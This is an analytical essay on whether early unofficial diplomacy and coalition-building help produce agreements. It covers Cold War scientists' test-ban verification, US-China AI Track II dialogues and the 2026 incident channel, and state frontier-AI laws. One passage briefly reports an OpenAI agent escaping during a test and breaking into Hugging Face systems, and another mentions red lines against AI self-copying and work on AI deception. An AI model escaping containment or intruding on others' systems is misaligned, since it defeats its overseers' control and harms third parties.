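This is Velikhov's own story, retold by a colleague. Accounts of how the project got permission differ. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, told an audience of physicists that Velikhov had Soviet government approval for the basic idea by 28 May. Cochran (2026), in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, said that Velikhov invited the Americans before getting all the permissions he needed, and never got them. Both could be partly true. In 1987 Velikhov still had to work with the people he might have bypassed, so Cochran had a good reason to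 say that he had approval.

Letting the stations in was the kind of act Kydd's theory requires, since it would have been a big risk for a government planning secret tests. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it insisted on switching the stations off around each test. Delays in getting staff back to restart them meant that they were down about half the time over the next few weeks. Still, the NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests, which the Soviet Union had not previously announced even afterwards.

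The model treats each government as a single actor, but neither was one. The deputy secretary of state sent the NRDC's chairman a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. Other American officials then refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of a different measuring method. Velikhov's team did not get to Nevada until 1988. A Soviet official who saw this as an act by "the United States" would have concluded that the Americans were acting in bad faith, while one who knew about the split in Washington might not have.

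The contacts also helped to sort real violations from imagined ones. In 1987 Velikhov took an American group, including three members of Congress, to a radar in Siberia that the US said broke the ABM Treaty. Its location did break the treaty. But some in Washington also feared that it would direct a missile defence, and the visitors could see from the spacing of its receivers that it was unsuited to that. The Soviet government later admitted the violation and began tearing the radar down.

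The political results took much longer than the six weeks. The House of Representatives voted for a limit on testing in August 1986, but supporters took another six years to win enough votes in the Senate. In October 1992, nine years after the FAS and Velikhov's group first exchanged letters, President George H. W. Bush signed a law to halt American tests. Governments finished negotiating a complete test ban in 1996. It still isn't in force, though every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998, according to von Hippel and Cochran.

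One of two earlier results came in 1988, when the two governments measured each other's nuclear explosions in an official joint experiment. Jeffrey Hughes, who interviewed Cochran and had served on Reagan's National Security Council, described it as partly an outgrowth of the scientists' project. His account is useful because he had worked on the government side, but the experiment used the method Reagan's officials had promoted all along, so it might have happened without the scientists' project.

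The other result is easier to trace. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, that the Soviet Union dilute the uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Mikhailov liked the idea. Between 1993 and 2013, the resulting deal turned 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads into reactor fuel. Mikhailov had also attended the 1986 workshop in Moscow. Cochran recalls that he said nothing there and that nobody knew who he was.

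### Leaders, crises or scientists?

The alternative explanation is that leaders made these agreements because their interests had changed or a crisis had frightened them, and that the scientists were present but did not cause the agreements. Each agreement has at least one such cause.

| Result | Time since unofficial contact | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | 6 years from the first Pugwash meeting | Public alarm about fallout, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 |
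| 1972 ABM Treaty | 15 years from the first Pugwash meeting | A general easing of tension between the two governments |
| 1992 halt to American tests | 9 years from the letters of 1983 | The Soviet Union had broken up in December 1991 |
| Uranium deal, from 1993 | 2 years from Neff's conversation with Mikhailov | Russia badly needed money |

The 1992 halt is especially weak evidence for trust, because the Soviet Union, the rival the US had needed to trust, no longer existed by then. A mass movement for a nuclear freeze, which drew about a million people to Central Park in June 1982, had also been pressuring Congress.

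Sceptics can also point out that the arms race continued for long periods while scientists were meeting. The Soviet stockpile of warheads didn't peak until about 1985, 28 years after the first Pugwash meeting. Velikhov's group had been talking to the FAS since 1983, but no American seismologist got near the Soviet test site until Gorbachev was in power. According to the publisher's summary of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, a 1999 book on these networks, many observers think the activists' influence was negligible and give the Reagan administration sole credit for ending the Cold War. In a review of the book, Abrams (2001) dismisses the claim that Reagan's hard line was vital, calling it part of a "conservative mythology".

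Much of the evidence that the contacts mattered comes from people who took part. The summary of Velikhov's *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear‐Weapon‐Free World* (1989), for example, credits Soviet scientists with persuading their leaders to downplay missile defence in the 1970s and 1980s. The participants know details that nobody else does, but they would naturally like to think their work made a difference.

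Evangelista worked in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Foreign Ministry, and reports learning "something of the impact" of Pugwash on Soviet policy. One of the most valuable documents was a report from September 1972 by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group. But Millionshchikov was trying to justify continued government support a few months after the ABM Treaty, so he had a strong reason to claim some of the credit for it. The archives support the view that Pugwash had some effect on Soviet policy, but it is much harder to establish from any archive that Soviet leaders would have decided differently without the scientists.

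Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts whose recognised knowledge of a subject gives them influence over policy. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a journal issue on international policy coordination is a standard starting point for the debate about such networks. These experts can matter most when leaders are unsure what their own interests require, which fits the ABM Treaty quite well. But cases like these can't show how often unofficial talks cause agreements, because people remember the talks that came before a treaty and forget the others. Leaders who already want a deal are also more likely to let their scientists travel, so talks and treaties would tend to occur together even if the talks had no effect.

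Most plausibly, unofficial contacts rarely create an opening but can help people use one. Gorbachev's wish to stop testing was not enough to overcome a reluctant Politburo or answer the American objection about verification. It helped a lot that someone arrived with seismometers within six weeks. This supports starting early, since nobody in 1983 could have known that the opening would come in 1985.

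A few early relationships may be enough, though, because people with old contacts can introduce newcomers. Cochran had the idea for the stations by January 1986 but knew almost no Soviet scientists. After trying and failing to go through the Soviet embassy, Cochran rang Stone to ask how to talk to Soviet scientists. The call led to an invitation to a meeting, where Cochran met a member of Velikhov's group, and by May Cochran was in Moscow.

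## American and Chinese talks on AI since 2019

American and Chinese experts began meeting on military AI in October 2019, more than four years before their governments held official talks on AI. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. If early unofficial contact makes such agreements possible, this case should show it, because the experts started so early and these two countries are the most likely to need the channel.

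### Fourteen rounds of unofficial talks

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, run one of the earliest of these Track II dialogues. Two private organizations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded it, and the teams meet in neutral countries (Brookings, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, April 2024). They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Some members have held high office. Colin Kahl, who heads the American team, was an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration (Brookings, 2025).

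The dialogue's main published product is a pair of glossaries, because the two countries can use the same phrase for different things. At the ninth round, in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions their governments had already published, without trying to agree on a single definition of each term. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared that August, and the teams added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Any lasting value the glossary has probably comes from experts on each side having vouched for their half and heard the other side explain its own.

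By April 2024, the teams had also agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The official step that most closely follows the dialogue's work came that November, when President Biden and President Xi endorsed the same principle.

Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American members who have worked in government, looked back on seven years of these meetings in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded in the summer. The podcast's published summary attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues, but both worry that AI could lead them into a war neither wants. This weakens one argument for starting early, which is that meeting over many years builds trust. The meetings have given participants some shared vocabulary and a sense of how the other side thinks,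 but they have not made the governments trust each other, and it isn't obvious that another seven years of meetings would.

Hass added that progress has been "very jagged". Some rounds seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become more productive. Someone who judged it after two unproductive rounds might have ended it just before it improved, though a dialogue that was never going to improve would have looked the same at that point.

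Scientists have their own series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Safe AI Forum convenes. They have met five times since October 2023, in Britain, China and Italy. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from both countries named five "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The July 2025 session in Shanghai dealt with deception by AI systems.

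China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in a student-oriented essay contest, argues that these contacts survived years of political tension because they never depended on political sponsors. Cooperation on climate change did, and it shrank when President Trump withdrew support in his first term. This independence also limits the experts' influence. The essay finds no way for the glossary's definitions to reach the American agency that sets technical standards, and the people who attend the dialogues mostly belong to different professional networks from those who brief Congress. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, but this makes their Western colleagues unsure whether they are speaking for themselves or for the government.

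### Geneva and the two years after it

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Before the officials met, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common objectives the talks could become a "ritual airing of grievances".

The officials met only once, in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called the attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and results. Their purposes also differed. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side, which saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship. The White House and the State Department led the American side, which focused on national security and governing the technology.

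By then the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met at least nine times, and one of their aims was to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. So a long unofficial dialogue did not produce a well-prepared official one. Hass thinks officials have to settle the agenda with each other before they meet, and outside experts can't do this for them.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes of the talks modest and names the nuclear statement of November 2024 as the most significant. The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but does not address many related uses of AI. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

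The two governments then held no official talks on AI for 28 months, until September 2026. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI safety within hours. In September 2025, a White House official told the UN Security Council that the US rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams kept meeting throughout.

Nobody was waiting for better analysis during those 28 months. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that experts were already discussing many of the technical issues and that the main obstacles were political. As deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, Xiao Qian has an interest in saying that the experts had done their part, but the dates are consistent with this account. The share of the delay spent on thinking, c in the formula for lead times, was therefore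 close to zero. An AI advisor in 2024, however capable, would have saved very little time unless it could also have made the leaders want to talk.

### From Beijing to Washington in four months

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, according to the aisafetychina newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18.

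Bessent said the US was interested in talks partly because Anthropic's Mythos model was a sudden advance, and he expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was already helping the largest American banks fix weaknesses in their software. In The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent also doubted that there would be talks if China were leading the race, and described a plan to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote the same week that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the US alone had defined.

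Events over the summer gave both governments more reason to talk. During a test, an OpenAI agent escaped and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's chief executive later told the Security Council that safeguards had stopped closed American models from helping with the defence, so staff used an open Chinese model.

In early September, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, published proposals for avoiding an accidental war. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes Jiang's idea of a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack, a quick message that the action was accidental,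 unauthorised or still under investigation might prevent retaliation. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals by 17 September.

Three days later Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to talk about trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI only in its last sentence. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the US used the meeting to propose a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. That same week, Trump told the UN that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

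On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a dialogue on AI and would create a channel for incidents. China confirmed this the next day. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside the American one, still uses "AI".

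### What the channel can do so far

The governments have said very little about how the channel will work. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain. Bessent said in remarks released on 11 November that the channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Six days later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving a warning, and neither side had announced a date for the exchange on AI due that month, according to EconoTimes'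 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There are no reports of anyone using the channel.

A more basic problem is that the governments may not know about an accident in time. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) compares the plan with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 American–Soviet agreement and send short, standard notices at any hour. Those notices concern weapons the governments own, but private companies own the most advanced AI models, and some of the recent break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, therefore thinks such a channel is pointless without regulation of AI companies.

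For a warning to be useful, the government where the accident happened has to learn of it and decide to admit it, and someone with authority in the other country has to receive the message in time and believe it. If each of these four steps had an 80% chance of success (an invented figure) and the steps were independent, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. Perfect detection of accidents would raise that to 51%. An AI system might help a lot with detection and translation, but getting an official to admit an embarrassing failure would be much harder.

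The channel would also miss some mistakes. In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly said that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) says that American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Nobody could have raised this as an AI incident while they still believed the report. The channel would have helped only if someone in Washington had doubted the report enough to ask Beijing about the ship.

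Agreeing to create a channel is weak evidence of good faith, since a government that planned to hide its accidents would probably agree too. Using the channel to report a serious accident that nobody else knew about would be much stronger evidence, because few governments acting in bad faith would do it.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The tone was warm, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

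Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report of the interview, has no news of the incident channel. The agreement seems to go further than the nuclear statement of 2024, but Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how it will work. Much depends on what counts as "major" and "involved". The word "involved" covers both a commander who spends an hour on a plan and one who has four seconds to press a button. Jiang had asked in September for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", fearing that the two countries would use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

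On the Monday before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Xiao had advised in September against imposing new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

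### What former officials expected

Shortly before the September summit, the newsletter ChinaTalk published a poll by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI. Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on AI safety. Seven respondents were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other six worked on Track II dialogues or AI safety. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks would lead to meaningful progress) and for value (how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks).

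Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They gave only two topics a better than 50% chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, on which the governments already had the 2024 statement, and using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software (code anyone can read and reuse). The Track II group rated nearly every topic as more feasible. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, the leading topics also included chemical and biological weapons and threats from non-state groups.

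The poll is too small to support firm conclusions about any single topic, and Kimmel found the respondents through professional contacts and referrals. None of the former officials was Chinese, so their answers provide little evidence of what Beijing would accept. The groups' different experiences may help explain the gap between them. The officials had taken part in talks that failed for reasons unrelated to the subject, such as China's decision to suspend several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. People in Track II may know more about the risks and what Chinese experts think of them, but they have chosen to spend years on this work, which few people do if they expect it to fail.

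The officials' pessimism may still be justified despite the September agreement. Kimmel notes that governments sometimes agree to talks because they want something to announce after a difficult summit, want to look responsible, or hope that talks will delay binding rules. A channel that existed only in two press statements would serve all three purposes.

### Groundwork or a change of mind at the top?

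This history could mean that years of groundwork made the steps of 2026 possible, or that the leaders reached an agreement within months once they wanted one. The table shows each official step measured both ways.

| Official step | Time since the first Brookings–Tsinghua round | Time since the presidents decided to talk |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | 4 years 7 months | 6 months |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | 5 years 1 month | 12 months |
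| New York talks and agreement on a channel, September 2026 | 6 years 11 months | 4 months |

The nuclear statement is the best evidence that the expert dialogues laid groundwork for official talks, since the experts had agreed on its principle first. An article in China-US Focus also credits such dialogues with "laying an important foundation" for those talks. But keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons is a familiar idea, and the two governments could have agreed on it without the experts' help.

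The hotline is harder to trace to any one dialogue, because many people were proposing something similar. Xiao and Cai both did in May. In June, NCAFP (2026), a report on a separate unofficial dialogue, recommended high-level channels for AI incidents. Two days before the White House announcement, Anthropic's chief executive asked the Security Council for a global alert system. Sisson and Jiang published about two weeks before the deal, which is late to have shaped an American proposal, although officials may have heard the idea privately long before.

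The timing fits the second reading better. Unofficial talks continued at much the same pace from 2024 to 2026, so they don't easily explain why the governments did nothing for two years and then moved quickly. A new model with alarming abilities, a series of break-ins and a full schedule of summits are better explanations. Hass pointed out in July that the presidents had announced the dialogue knowing they would meet again in September, which gave their officials a deadline.

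The officials who reached the agreement weren't the ones who had met in Geneva, either. Bessent and He ran the talks in New York, which China's commerce ministry called the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the mechanism's eighth round, and Bessent and He already had a working routine, so they could add AI to the agenda. Their existing relationship probably helped, although the governments had built it to negotiate over tariffs. This suggests that a general channel between senior officials may be more useful than a specialised one that nobody powerful uses, but a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks as well.

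Edelman's modest defence of Track II is that people in government don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" or "50-page studies", so they depend on outsiders for ideas, and they can deny any connection with an idea that goes badly. AI advisors will soon write the studies, if they don't already. It is harder for them to find out what a Chinese general would accept, because the general has to be willing to tell them. If unofficial dialogues stay valuable, it will probably be as a deniable way to find out such things.

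Even the second reading gives some support to starting early. Between May and September, the governments only promised to build a channel, and by mid-November they had not said when anyone could use it, so the wait had already reached six months. In an intelligence explosion, a government that asked for a channel only after a frightening accident might get one designed for models that were already out of date.

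The groundwork may matter more in the next stage, when officials have to decide what counts as an incident. *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026) describes how more than 40 members of the Brookings and Tsinghua teams met in Munich in February 2026 and worked on what each side means by "loss of control" of an AI system. Officials who build on that work could avoid months of argument over definitions. If they start over instead, it will be hard to argue that the fourteen rounds brought the channel about any sooner.

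## How political coalitions form and what they can win

The experts in the American–Chinese dialogues could offer their governments ideas but had little power to make anyone act on them. People who want a new law at home can put more pressure on politicians, especially if several groups push for it together. In 2024 a coalition of AI safety groups, researchers, unions and young activists tried and failed to get California to regulate the most advanced AI models. A year later many of the same people won a weaker law, and two other states soon passed similar ones.

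### How separate groups become a coalition

A leading theory of such campaigns is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier introduced in 1988. It has since become a general theory of policy change, according to *Plus ça Change, Plus C'est La Même Chose* (Wellstead, 2017). Sabatier's coalitions include legislators, officials, researchers and journalists as well as campaign groups, and shared beliefs hold them together. Some of these beliefs are basic values, such as how far to trust markets, which people almost never give up. Beliefs about a whole policy area, such as whether governments should regulate AI developers at all, change slowly. People give way much more easily on details like the size of a fine.

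The groups in a coalition have to agree on what a law should do, but they can want it for different reasons. A union worried about jobs and a researcher worried about human extinction might both want AI companies to publish their safety plans.

Groups that care less about the main aim may need something else in return for their help. Both California bills included CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. The second bill gave unions three of the 14 seats on the body planning the cluster and required that body to try to place it within the University of California, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The state's union federation and the university both supported the bill. CalCompute gave them a reason to help, though their support doesn't prove that it won them over.

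Coalition partners also have to learn which of them keep their promises. They find out when an opponent offers one of them a private deal, or when a bill's author has to choose whose favourite clause to cut. This is hard to learn before there is a bill worth fighting over.

Most coalitions then lose. Let p be the chance of winning on any one attempt, and r the chance that the coalition holds together after a defeat. If it can try as often as it likes, its chance of ever winning is

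p / (1 − (1 − p)r)

The table uses invented values.

| Chance of winning each attempt (p) | Chance of surviving a defeat (r) | Wins within three attempts | Ever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 44% | 46% |
| 30% | 90% | 61% | 81% |
| 60% | 50% | 74% | 75% |

An AI advisor could raise p, a coalition's chance of winning each attempt, by drafting a better bill or working out which legislators are undecided. It would probably do less for r, the chance that the coalition survives a loss, because that depends on whether its members still want to work together after losing. Raising r from 50% to 90% helps more than doubling p if the coalition has unlimited attempts, but less if it has only three. So someone who expects an intelligence explosion within three legislative sessions should care less about a coalition's durability and more about winning soon.

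Sabatier also argued that researchers should study policy change over a decade or more, because evidence takes years to change minds and a law has to operate for a while before anyone can judge it. A coalition can win in less time, but researchers who stop early may misjudge the result. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, four months before California's governor vetoed the first California bill, so at that point Colorado looked like the success. But by May 2026 California had a law in force, and that month Colorado replaced its own with one that dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to a privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

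Weible, Sabatier and McQueen (2009), in *Themes and Variations*, reviewed 80 applications of the framework and found that its hypotheses usually held up. They were less sure why members leave coalitions or how outside events lead to new policy. Sabatier was reviewing his own theory, so some caution is warranted. Pierce, Peterson and colleagues (2017), in *There and Back Again*, catalogued another 161 applications from 2007 to 2014. A study of a single dispute can show that a coalition existed and stayed together, but it can't easily show that the dispute would have ended differently without one.

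### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the first California bill, SB 1047. Its sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. The Assembly passed it 49 to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state attorney general could have held developers liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

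The coalitions for and against the bill were unusual. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Hollywood actors and unions, and Elon Musk among the supporters. The opponents included Google, Meta and three prominent Democrats, among them Nancy Pelosi. Wiener is also a Democrat, so the dispute was not between the parties. The paper also lists OpenAI as a supporter, but OpenAI had written to Wiener to oppose the bill.

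Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on more evidence, and convened a group of experts to advise on them. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised the bill.

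Wiener's second bill, SB 53, reached its first committee vote less than six months after the veto. Two of the three original sponsors returned, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. Before the final votes, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed 48 organisations in support, including the sponsors, and eight against. The supporters included unions, children's advocates, privacy campaigners and the state Democratic Party, as well as AI safety groups. Most opponents were business and technology associations.

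SB 53 mainly required the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. Wiener gave up more to meet objections as the bill moved through the legislature. He dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the annual revenue threshold for the full rules from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

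Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, still objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and the paperwork impractical, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

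### New York, Illinois and Utah

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Technology companies pressed for changes (New York Law Journal, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The final version dropped outside audits and lowered the fines, but companies still have to report incidents within 72 hours (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

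| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Main oversight body | New state board | Existing emergency office | New office in the financial regulator |

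In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker said Congress should pass something similar (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill, but the White House wrote to oppose it and it died in the state Senate. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Fiefia then unseated a state senator.

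### The fight over federal preemption

All of these laws depend on Congress leaving states free to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected. Child-safety groups, musicians worried about AI copies of their voices, and 17 Republican governors also objected.

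Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, tried to save it by agreeing with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, on a five-year version with exceptions for protecting children and performers. Blackburn withdrew about a day later because she decided the exceptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove it once they knew they had lost.

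The campaign took about seven weeks, which is evidence against the claim that coalitions always take years to build. Most of its members had organised long before, for other purposes, and attorneys general already had a routine for writing joint letters. The AI safety groups gained a great deal from networks they hadn't built. But those allies had joined to stop something, which is easier than agreeing on a replacement.

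Republican leaders tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When Congress didn't act, President Trump signed an executive order in December that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later states were regulating AI more than before.

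In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group also said the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

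Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would set national rules for the largest developers and require the independent audits that California and New York had given up (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills got through House committees that summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

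By late November, still no federal law overrode state AI rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, which should help Trahan's version there, but a bill would still need to pass the Senate and get Trump's signature.

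### Relationships, events or a weaker bill?

Newsom probably signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 mainly because lawmakers had reduced what companies would have to do. That was the biggest change between the bills. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, applied to SB 53 as well, and SB 53's full rules covered only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. New York's governor also accepted a law only after lawmakers weakened it, which supports this explanation.

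The expert group also helped by giving Newsom a way to support regulation without reversing himself, since SB 53 followed advice he had asked for. The Senate vote on 1 July 2025 helped too by removing the threat of a moratorium, and Wiener added the main transparency rules to SB 53 that month.

Existing relationships did the most to keep the campaign going after the veto. Wiener and two of the three sponsors already knew each other, and they knew what the industry would fight hardest and which unions would turn up. They had a new bill in committee within months. Even a weak bill needed supporters to write it and find votes for it. A determined senator might have managed with new partners, though, and nobody can test that.

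AI might not have saved much time either. An AI advisor could perhaps have drafted the expert group's report in a day instead of about nine months, but California's legislature finishes most of its work in September, so Newsom would probably have received the bill at about the same time. A report drafted that quickly might also have done less to win over SB 1047's critics than one that some of them had helped to write.

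The laws may prove more useful than their requirements suggest. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (*Trust but Verify*, 2026) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, and one of them now works at the California emergency office that receives the incident reports. They also think the state needs a stronger system for checking companies' claims and a response to the risk of an intelligence explosion. The coalition has won the right to some information, but no state can yet use these laws to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

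### The cost of picking a fight

Early campaigning can also provoke a better-funded opposition. In August 2025, weeks after the moratorium failed, investors and an OpenAI executive launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with about $100 million to push for light national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, followed with substantial backing from Anthropic and called for stronger safeguards.

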